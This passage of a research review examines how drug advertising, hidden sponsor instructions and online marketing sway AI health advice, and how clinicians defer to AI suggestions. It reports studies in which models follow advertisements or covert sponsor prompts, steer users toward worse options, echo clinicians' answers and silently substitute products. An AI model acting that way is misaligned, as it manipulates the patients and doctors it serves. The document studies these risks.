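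Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped to design. We can't tell from this how many of those prescriptions the alerts caused, since some patients would have received the drugs anyway. But the purpose of the alerts is clear. *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (HHS OIG, 2020), a notice from the US health department's inspector general, reports that in January 2020 Practice Fusion admitted to a kickback scheme aimed at increasing opioid prescriptions and agreed to pay $145 million. About $26 million of that was criminal fines and forfeitures, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2020). The rest settled civil claims, some of them about what the company had said its software could do, so the $145 million was not all for the alerts.

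The details became public because federal prosecutors investigated. Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* (2020) lists offices in Vermont and Northern California among those that led the civil investigations, and Vermont's also led the criminal one. The evidence included a payment, a written rule for when the alert should appear, and the text of the alert. Anyone who obtained the rule could compare it with a medical guideline, but there may be no such rule when an advertisement influences a language model.

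### A labelled advertisement before the case

Mahmud Omar, who led the Mount Sinai study of patient labels, has since tested advertising with another team. Their paper, *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the team gave 12 models 33 cases written by physicians, with and without a real drug advertisement immediately before the case. The patient's details and the treatment choices were the same in both versions. The team analysed 258,559 responses.

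In the main experiment, each model had to choose one of four drugs. The advertisement was clearly labelled as paid and described the product without asking the model to recommend it, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (Jeannot, 2026), a summary for French-speaking doctors.

Models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it. If the advertisement rarely turned a model away from the drug, it changed about 13 of every 65 answers that would otherwise have named a different drug, or one in five. The advertised drug went from 0% of responses to 100% in only four of the 396 possible combinations of a model and a case (12 models and 33 cases). This happened with dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure, in two models.

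The effect also varied widely between developers. The advertisement raised how often the models chose the drug by more than 20 percentage points in all three of Google's Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the study, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. These were the February 2026 versions, and newer ones may behave differently. The Claude results suggest that a model can read an advertisement without following it, so the problem looks fixable. Developers already train models to ignore instructions hidden in web pages, and some of that training may carry over to advertisements, but the comparison doesn't show why the models differed.

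When models explained their choice freely, only 29.9% of responses mentioned the advertisement, from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6, so most gave the reader no warning. The models' stated confidence did not change either. Answers that chose the promoted drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers. Part of that difference would exist even if the advertisement had no influence, because an answer that recommends a drug has to give reasons for it, and the advertisement presumably listed the usual ones.

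Omar told Shryock that he was surprised by "how reasonable the answers often appeared". The advertisements shifted the choice among acceptable options but did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs, so a test that only checks answers against guidelines would probably find nothing wrong.

A neutral paragraph about the same drug might also have shifted the models' choices, since they tend to use whatever text comes with a question. Comparing an advertisement with no advertisement can't show how much of the shift came from the promotional language and how much from the mention of the drug. The distinction hardly matters to a patient, because companies pay for the mention. It matters more to a developer, who might otherwise train a model to discount sales language and find that a plainly worded advertisement still works.

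The team did not measure whether the changed recommendations altered prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health.

### Does the model read the advertisement?

How well the experiment matches real products depends mostly on where those products put their advertisements. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes generative advertising from advertisements that a website displays next to a finished answer. In generative advertising, the system writes its answer from both the user's question and a sponsor's material, so the sponsor can affect what the answer recommends, which a displayed advertisement cannot do. Omar's team placed the advertisement in the text that the model read.

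OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in users of its Free and Go plans (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Advertising and large language models*). OpenAI says that the advertisements are clearly labelled, stay separate from the main answer and do not influence it, and that advertisers do not receive users' conversations.

If the model never receives the advertisement's text, the effect that Omar's team measured cannot occur. Showing an advertisement in a separate box doesn't prove this, because the website can also include the text in what the model reads. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence answers. If that is true, either the model doesn't receive the text or the text has no effect on its answers, but users cannot check this by looking at the page.

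Advertising could also reach a model even if the developer didn't intend it. A user might paste in a drug advertisement and ask whether the drug would suit them, or the software might retrieve a web page containing an advertisement. The experiment resembles these situations more than it does ChatGPT's labelled boxes. But it used a single advertisement and one question per conversation, whereas a real patient may ask ten questions and mention the drug several times.

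OpenAI's promise about conversations does not rule out sharing other data. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, cites earlier research that found that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity share consumer data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics. This finding is compatible with OpenAI's promise, because consumer data need not include what people typed. Google has expanded advertising within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, according to Crossman and colleagues.

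Clinicians' tools get their advertising money from a different source. Drug and device advertising pays for OpenEvidence, which doctors often use to ask about treatment, so an advertiser can reach a doctor around the time the doctor is choosing a drug. The advertisement may influence the doctor directly, even if the answer beside it is neutral.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises journals against selling advertisements to run beside editorial content about the same product. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* says that certain AI tools for clinicians now place advertisements this way. EBSCO has an interest in the complaint because it sells a subscription tool that competes with these free ones, but the committee's advice is independent of EBSCO. A service that licenses journal articles could therefore place an advertisement beside an answer drawn from them in a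 way that the journals' own standards discourage.

Omar's team did not test specialised medical tools, so their results are not evidence that OpenEvidence's answers favour its advertisers. A fair test would compare the same product with and without advertising, and record both its answers and the doctors' choices. If only the choices changed, the advertisements would be influencing doctors directly rather than through the model's answers.

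A licensing agreement with one publisher gives that publisher's trials an advantage over equally good trials that the software can read only in summary, though full articles from good journals are probably better sources than whatever a web search finds. *Advertising in AI systems* calls this kind of influence "paid visibility" and suggests that AI companies could charge for access to licensed material. The paper discusses how the business could develop and does not establish that any medical service ranks evidence by payment. The licensed articles may also reflect commercial influence, as guidelines do through their authors' financial ties.

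### Instructions that the user never sees

The nearest equivalent to Practice Fusion's alert would be a sentence in a product's standing instructions that favors a sponsor. Experiments outside medicine suggest that many models would follow it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) measured how often 12 models promoted a sponsored option when nudged to do so. In one test, the user was in financial distress and the sponsor was a payday lender. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, recommended the lender in all 200 trials, and ten models with freely downloadable weights did so in 958 of 1,000. These rates may not carry over to medicine, because developers may have trained their models to be more careful about drugs than about loans. But they show that a model can promote a sponsor's product even when it is plainly bad for the user.

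In the same research, a request for a table, about thirty tokens long, defeated the sponsored recommendations, probably because a table makes the model set out the alternatives and compare them on the same points. Jeannot similarly advises doctors to ask the model for the alternatives and its reasons for preferring one, and to be suspicious of a preference with no clinical justification. This advice is sensible, but a model that has absorbed an advertisement's claims may be able to give a clinical justification too.

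In an experiment published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested whether hidden instructions of this kind also influence users. They gave 233 participants everyday decisions, including choosing a weight-loss medication. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral, some had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and some had those instructions plus a set of established influence tactics.

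The advisers with a secret aim multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly 5 to 8, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). If 10 in 100 people would have preferred the worse option anyway, multiplying the odds by 5 raises that number to about 36, and multiplying by 8 raises it to about 47. In the financial scenarios, which included the medication, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

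Only one of the six scenarios involved medication, and participants were not treating a real illness, so people might take more care over a real prescription. But the promoted options were deliberately poor, and some of the products did not exist. Users would have much less reason to object if a sponsor asked a model to favour one good drug over another.

### Getting into the answer without paying for a place

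Models learn from public text and retrieve it, so a company can also influence them by influencing what people write. The best indication that brand names affect recommendations comes from a study in the journal Nature Health, described in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026). Five leading models overwhelmingly favoured particular drug products over alternatives with the same active ingredient. The favoured products tended to be well known and prominent online, and the models' choices often differed from what doctors prescribe. In a simulation, following the models' choices substantially raised spending on medicines.

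Products with the same active ingredient usually have similar medical effects, so medical evidence can explain less of this preference than it could of a preference between two different drugs. The association with online prominence doesn't prove that marketing caused the preference, because an older brand may be prominent because researchers tested it first and wrote about it under that name. Wanjek also points out that agreement between several models doesn't make their advice impartial. A hospital that consulted a jury of models, as Chandak and colleagues discuss, could get the same famous brand from every model.

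Public relations firms now sell help with influencing AI answers. In *Pharma Spent 8 Billion on TV the Chatbox Shrugged*, Ronn Torossian, founder of the agency 5WPR, tells drug companies that "Citation share is the new market share." He argues that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk did well in AI answers because they added to the "editorial and reference record" about their drugs, and that competitors who rely on television should do the same.

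His agency, 5WPR, asked four chatbots 24 questions, three times each. Its *Pharma & Rx AI Visibility Index 2026* (2026) reports that Pfizer appeared in 175 of the 288 answers (60.8%) and Eli Lilly in 128 (44.4%). The 95% interval it gives for Pfizer, 55.0% to 66.2%, is too narrow because it treats the answers as independent, although they came from only 24 questions. The counts also don't distinguish between answers that recommended a company's drug, criticised it or mentioned it in passing. 5WPR profits if drug companies worry about their ranking.

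Drug companies may pay for this sort of visibility, because they already pay for it in search engines. The pharmaphorum article *Pharma's search loophole is a preview of what comes next* describes research on two years of search advertisements linked to the website of Ozempic, a diabetes drug. The advertisements cost an estimated $7.5 million and brought 2.4 million visits, or about $3 a visit. They covered more than 15,000 search terms, many of which had nothing to do with diabetes.

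If a company publishes a good trial in full and in plain language, models will probably describe the drug more accurately. But companies have a reason to do this for their own products, and nobody has a comparable reason to do it for waiting, stopping a drug or taking a cheap generic. Commercial text can therefore be accurate in every sentence and still lead models to give more information about the products companies promote than about the alternatives.

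Crossman and colleagues worry that someone could use the cruder method of flooding the internet with favourable articles, reviews and AI-generated pages until a treatment or surgeon appears to have wide support. Alber and colleagues' experiment with contaminated training text makes this plausible, but Crossman and colleagues give no example of anyone doing it to promote a medical product.

Private clinics already benefit from the way chatbots choose sources. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, all of which have links to stem cell treatment. The university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. This could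 happen without anyone trying to influence the chatbots, because clinics have a financial reason to publish pages about the treatments they sell, and those pages may match a parent's question better than a cautious journal article.

There is still little evidence that commercial steering is widespread in consumer health. A review, *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, found only two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand choice in that field, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering. The review's stronger results come from outside consumer health. In one study, seven models writing computer code consistently preferred certain providers and sometimes silently replaced a service the user had asked for. In another, models ranked their owners' products slightly higher than benchmark results justified, by about 0.2 places.

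Because of its design, the Lancet Digital Health experiment could not show whether any company has put drug advertisements in the input to a model that answers patients or doctors.

Commercial pressure may also partly offset models' other biases. Drug advertising would counter models' tendency to suggest tests more readily than drugs, but only for drugs with a marketing budget. A model subject to both influences might recommend medication about as often as doctors do but still favour the wrong products.

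### Insurers and hospitals

An insurer generally saves money when patients choose cheaper care, and a hospital paid for each service earns more when patients receive more services. The growth-hormone case suggests that it would not be technically hard to make a model favor these interests, but there is no good public evidence that an insurer or hospital has secretly done so.

Their influence would not always hurt patients. An insurer that told a model to prefer the cheapest product with a given active ingredient would correct the brand preference that Wanjek describes, with little or no medical harm. But if the insurer also told the model to save money on growth hormone, a 14-year-old could miss out on a treatment that he wants and his doctor considers reasonable.

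## Do clinicians follow AI advice when it is wrong, and what protects them?

A sponsor's hidden instruction changes a patient's care only if somebody acts on the model's advice. People usually trust clinicians, who have medical training, to check each suggestion and discard the bad ones. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice, because wrong answers are easy to count.

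### Planted errors

In an early experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists categorized about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

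Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller effect in a much larger group. In their randomised study of 457 clinicians, a systematically biased AI model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026).

Unlike these older systems, language models produce fluent arguments for their answers, and doctors can usually choose whether to consult them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested this situation in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult a GPT-4o recommendation for each case as well as ordinary references. Half of the physicians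 received error-free recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

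The average understates the gap in the flawed cases, because both groups saw sound advice on the other three. If scores on those three did not differ, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably even larger among those who did.

The comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from flawed advice with any benefit from good advice. If physicians without AI would have scored 80%, for example, then flawed advice lowered scores by about 7 points, and the remaining 5 points of the unadjusted gap came from good advice. The trial had no group without AI, so the real split is unknown. The mammography figures have the same problem.

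Clinicians can also accept advice that they distrust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of which were wrong, and learned after every decision whether the recommendation had been correct. Despite this feedback, they accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. They rated their trust in the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. The participants came from a paid online panel that did not verify their credentials, and no patient depended on their answers, so the 50% is probably a poor guide to what nurses do at work.

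Evidence from real clinics is rarer. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of 1,469 encounters at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a language model. Reviewers judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. Some clinicians may have planned the same thing before they saw the advice. The reviewers also found 118 encounters in which an existing risk was fully mitigated, so the tool may have done more good than harm overall.

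### Clinicians who ignore the advice

Some groups of clinicians are less easily influenced by AI advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, then showed them an AI system's answer and let them revise their own.

- In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in 139 of these (10.0%).
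- In 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. They kept the right answer in 487 of these (85.6%) and gave it up in 82 (14.4%).

The net gain was 57 right answers out of 5,352, or about 1%. These dermatologists resisted wrong advice fairly well, but they resisted right advice just as often. Resisting wrong advice is not enough on its own, since a doctor who ignored the software altogether would do so every time.

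*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) also found a low rate of outright reversals. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. They abandoned a correct first assessment after wrong advice about 7% of the time, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier research on other specialties. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give the same number when they estimate a percentage twice.

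Low figures like this one can mislead because they depend heavily on the denominator. The dermatologists' 82 lost answers were 14.4% of the cases in which the AI could have misled them, but only 1.5% of all cases. A hospital with very accurate software could report a tiny rate of automation bias across all cases even if its doctors accepted every mistake the software made.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

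Deferring to AI is often the right choice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 American physicians to diagnose up to six written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. The physicians with GPT-4 therefore had access to better answers than their own but gained almost nothing, perhaps partly because they did not know how to prompt the model.

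A second trial, on management decisions, had a better result. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians worked through five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. Management decisions are closer than diagnoses to choices that depend on patients' values, but graders scored the physicians' answers against a fixed list of good ones.

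The best evidence of benefit comes from image reading, which doesn't usually involve language models. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomised nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software flagged suspicious growths, compared with 40.4% without it.

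Whether even these results are an improvement depends partly on what the patient values. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people died. Software that finds more adenomas will tend to lead to more treatment. Someone who dreads cancer may welcome every additional finding, while someone else may prefer fewer procedures for growths that might never have caused trouble.

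The Kenyan clinics later hosted one of the few trials to follow patients after the consultation. The trial, which involved 9,691 patients, tested a language model inside the medical record that compared what the clinician entered with national guidelines and flagged concerns in green, yellow or red. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that independent clinicians, who did not know which records involved AI, gave higher ratings to treatment plans made with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, which is not a meaningful difference. Most illnesses in primary care get better anyway, and the researchers think a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on serious outcomes.

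Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled earlier trials and found that clinicians with a model did not always do better than the model alone, though they call the evidence highly uncertain. If a model diagnoses better than its users, a hospital has an incentive to discourage doctors from overriding it, because doing so can raise diagnostic accuracy. This makes sense for questions with a right answer. But a doctor who has learned to defer to the model on diagnoses may also defer to it on which of two reasonable operations to recommend, where its diagnostic accuracy gives it no special authority.

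### Experience and time pressure

Clinical experience is the best-supported protection against wrong AI advice. Two small studies separate experienced readers from beginners more sharply than the mammography experiment did. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with a sensible or misleading AI estimate of cancer risk. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist.

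| Task and measure | Beginners, right or no advice | Beginners, wrong advice | Most experienced, right or no advice | Most experienced, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: right category | about 80% | 19.8% | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Breast-imaging reports: right management | 77.3% | 45.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Brain scans without an aneurysm: rated unremarkable | 63.3% | 23.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

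The advanced residents in Turkey seemed to recognise the bad estimates. On a five-point scale, their median confidence was 5 in sensible estimates and 1 in misleading ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage residents. Their resistance was better than the dermatologists' because it depended on the quality of the advice. But there were only ten residents at each level, and the brain-scan study had about three readers per group. The mammography experiment suggests that experienced readers can also be badly misled.

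Doctors often consult AI about conditions outside their specialty, where their experience may not help much. For example, an oncologist with 20 years of practice is close to a beginner when she asks about a heart rhythm.

Routine use of AI may also weaken the skills that help experienced clinicians catch its mistakes. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced it. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, a clinic could lose its ability to catch the software's mistakes while its results with the software still looked good.

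The evidence on time pressure is more limited. Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of their images. Wrong advice did not overturn correct judgements more often under the limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, and the experts relied more on the AI. Choudhury and colleagues gave one of their groups 45 seconds per case, but that group also saw different cases, so the effect of the limit can't be separated from the effect of the cases.

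Most other trials allowed plenty of time. The physicians in Qazi's trial had more than 12 minutes for each case, with no patient to examine and no notes to write. A doctor in a busy clinic might have a minute to read the model's answer. But doctors have a stronger reason to be careful with a real patient than with a written case, so it's unclear whether the trials overstate or understate how much doctors defer to AI.

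### Training and explanations

In Qazi's trial, wrong AI advice still had a large effect on physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in critical evaluation. This is sometimes taken to show that such training fails, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, and they might have done even worse.

Immediate feedback did not solve the problem either. Choudhury's participants learned after each case whether the advice had been wrong, and their trust fell by an average of only 0.027 points per case, or about half a point from the first case to the last. Perhaps they would have learned faster if the errors had followed a pattern, since a nurse who knows only that a system is wrong about half the time can't tell which advice to reject.

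For AI that reads images, the usual explanation is a highlighted area showing which part of the picture influenced the result. This gives clinicians something to check, but a diagnosis can be wrong even when it is based on the right part of the picture. In Jabbour's study, explanations of this kind did not significantly protect clinicians from the biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes a study in which highlighting also added little to good advice. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and highlighting, and the last increase could have been due to chance.

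Language models can explain their answers in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and images (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). One group had no AI. Each of the other groups saw GPT-4's output in a different form, either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

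| Form of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 5.0 (may be chance) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 (may be chance) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

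The two figures in a range are for cases where the explanation was correct and cases where it was not. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice errors. Their results support this when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% of the time without it. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept good advice. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, though the format's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

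The harm from the ranked list is surprising, because showing alternatives seems like a safeguard. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so readers stop looking for a sixth. The finding rests on few cases, since GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20. Even so, it gives designers reason to doubt that showing more options will reduce steering. For example, a patient may never hear that waiting is an option if the model lists five treatments and leaves it out.

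Radiologists also paid little attention to whether the explanation was correct. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty step-by-step reasoning, they agreed with it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. Clinicians who judge an explanation by its conclusion will have trouble noticing when a reasonable recommendation is one-sided.

### Forming a view first

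People who see a number or an opinion before deciding for themselves tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. One possible remedy is to have clinicians decide first and consult the model afterwards. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with consulting the model first. The trial involved 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with the clinician's, point out disagreements and criticise both.

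Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first with ordinary references scored 75%, then 82% after revising their answers with the AI. Some of that improvement may have come from taking a second look, which can't be ruled out because no group revised its answers without AI. The overall difference between the two orders could have been chance, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

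Anchoring may still be harmful. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so being pulled towards its answers usually helped. If the researchers had planted errors, the same pull would presumably have lowered scores, and committing to an answer first might have helped. The order that works best when the advice is good may well give the least protection when it is wrong, but the trial was not designed to test wrong advice.

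Physicians who decided first could still be misled by bad suggestions. After they consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of all cases. Committing to an answer first doesn't affect everyone the same way. The physicians in Google's guideline study revised their initial plans heavily, while the dermatologists barely changed their answers.

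Everett and colleagues noticed that clinicians' answers also influenced the model. Clinicians pasted their answers in along with the case, and the model had been told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, the model's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's 3% of the time when the prompt left out the clinician's answers, and 48% of the time when it included them. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may get their own diagnoses back and become more confident in them.

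An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), connects this to training that rewards models for pleasing the people who rate them. Software could avoid the problem by recording the clinician's answer but hiding it from the model until the model had finished its own. This would keep the two opinions independent and leave a record of what the clinician intended before the advice arrived. The instruction in Everett's trial was a much weaker safeguard, because the model had already been given the text it was supposed to ignore.

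### Warning lights and withheld advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the Pakistani trial, is the most encouraging test of a remedy. The team gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

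Qazi and colleagues found that physicians given the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be trivial or very large. The trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell whether the benchmark figure had any effect. The light probably accounted for most of the benefit, because it marked which cases deserved a second look, which general training can't do.

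The light is also AI advice. If the three models missed an error, a green light might make physicians less careful than they would have been without one. Planted errors are a favourable test because the researchers chose clinically significant mistakes, and there was no reason for the other models to make the same ones. But models may share a preference for one option. In the VALUEPRISM dilemmas, they agreed with one another more often than physicians did, so three models might well give a green light to a preference they all had.

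Another approach is to say nothing when the advice is likely to be wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin mention a strategy that reduced automation bias by withholding some recommendations. The case for doing so depends on four numbers. Let q be the chance that the advice is right, a the clinician's accuracy with right advice, b the accuracy with wrong advice, and c the accuracy with none. Showing the advice helps on average only if

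qa + (1 − q)b > c, or equivalently q > (c − b) / (a − b)

The early-stage residents in Turkey were correct 77.3% of the time when the software's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The study did not measure their accuracy without the software. If it was 65%, the software should hide its estimate whenever the chance that the estimate is right falls below about 62%. If it was 70%, the threshold rises to about 77%. The advanced residents were almost equally accurate whether the estimate was right or wrong, so showing or hiding it would have made little difference. The best threshold therefore depends on the clinician, and setting it requires knowing how clinicians perform unaided, which many of these trials left out.

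The absence of an AI warning can also mislead clinicians. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI missed a cancer, presumably because the lack of a warning reassured them. Software should at least notify users when it is withholding advice.

The approach also relies on the software detecting its own uncertainty, and it would fail against steering for that reason. The models in the VALUEPRISM experiment answered about as consistently when physicians were divided as when they agreed, so software that withheld advice when a model's answers varied would still have shown most of the recommendations in the divided cases.

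### Advice that leans without being wrong

Nearly all of these trials depend on an error that a sufficiently knowledgeable clinician could catch. When both options are acceptable, there is no error, and accuracy can't measure how far the advice moved the decision. Research on advice-taking has a measure that can. Rosbach and colleagues describe it as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

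If a doctor plans a dose of 10 units, sees a suggestion of 20 and gives 15, the doctor has moved halfway towards the advice and given it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners gave an AI system's estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54. In their own experiment, which used a related method, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. This influence is less visible than the 7% of judgements that wrong advice overturned, but it would also apply to slanted advice.

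The study closest to a trial of slanted advice is *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. For each patient, they saw either no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple explanation. The AI suggestions shifted their prescriptions significantly, but the other doctors' doses did not. Adding an explanation did not increase the AI's influence.

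In that trial, doctors' experience and attitudes to AI did not predict their AI-supported decisions, although experience helped in most of the trials with planted errors. This may be because experience helps people recognise a mistake, and a slightly higher dose within the normal range doesn't look like one. Doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness also did not correlate with whether it had changed their prescriptions, so asking clinicians whether an adviser influenced them may reveal very little.

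There is a hint of the same thing in the Kenyan trial. Clinicians with the AI tool prescribed antibiotics about as often as the others, but spent less on them because they made more cost-conscious choices. This was probably good for patients and clinics. But the advice also shifted prescriptions towards one kind of option with no sign that the alternatives were mistakes. A tool that tended to recommend an expensive drug could shift prescriptions towards it in the same way.

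None of these studies tests whether doctors notice when an AI favours one treatment, and no published trial appears to have tested this directly. Rules that rely on human oversight assume that the overseer will notice a problem. A direct test would give each clinician one of two accurate AI advisers, one that leans towards surgery and one that leans towards waiting, for patients who could reasonably choose either. If 60 of 100 patients were offered surgery under the first adviser and 45 of 100 under the second, the difference of 15 would be due to the advisers, apart from chance. Researchers could then ask the clinicians whether their adviser had seemed to favour one option.

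## Does AI advice change what patients want and what care they receive?

No one has yet run that test on clinicians, but Chen and colleagues ran a related one on patients. They offered some patients a chatbot before a hospital appointment and compared the care they received with that of patients who were offered nothing.

### A chatbot before the appointment

The trial ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, south-western China. Patients there book specialists directly, without a family doctor to advise them first, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes. The researchers randomly split 179 physicians into two groups. Each online booking with the 117 physicians in the first group had a 50% chance of including access to the chatbot. Patients of the 62 physicians in the second group never had access. The first group had 5,828 completed visits with chatbot access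 and 5,838 without it, and the second group had 6,010 completed visits.

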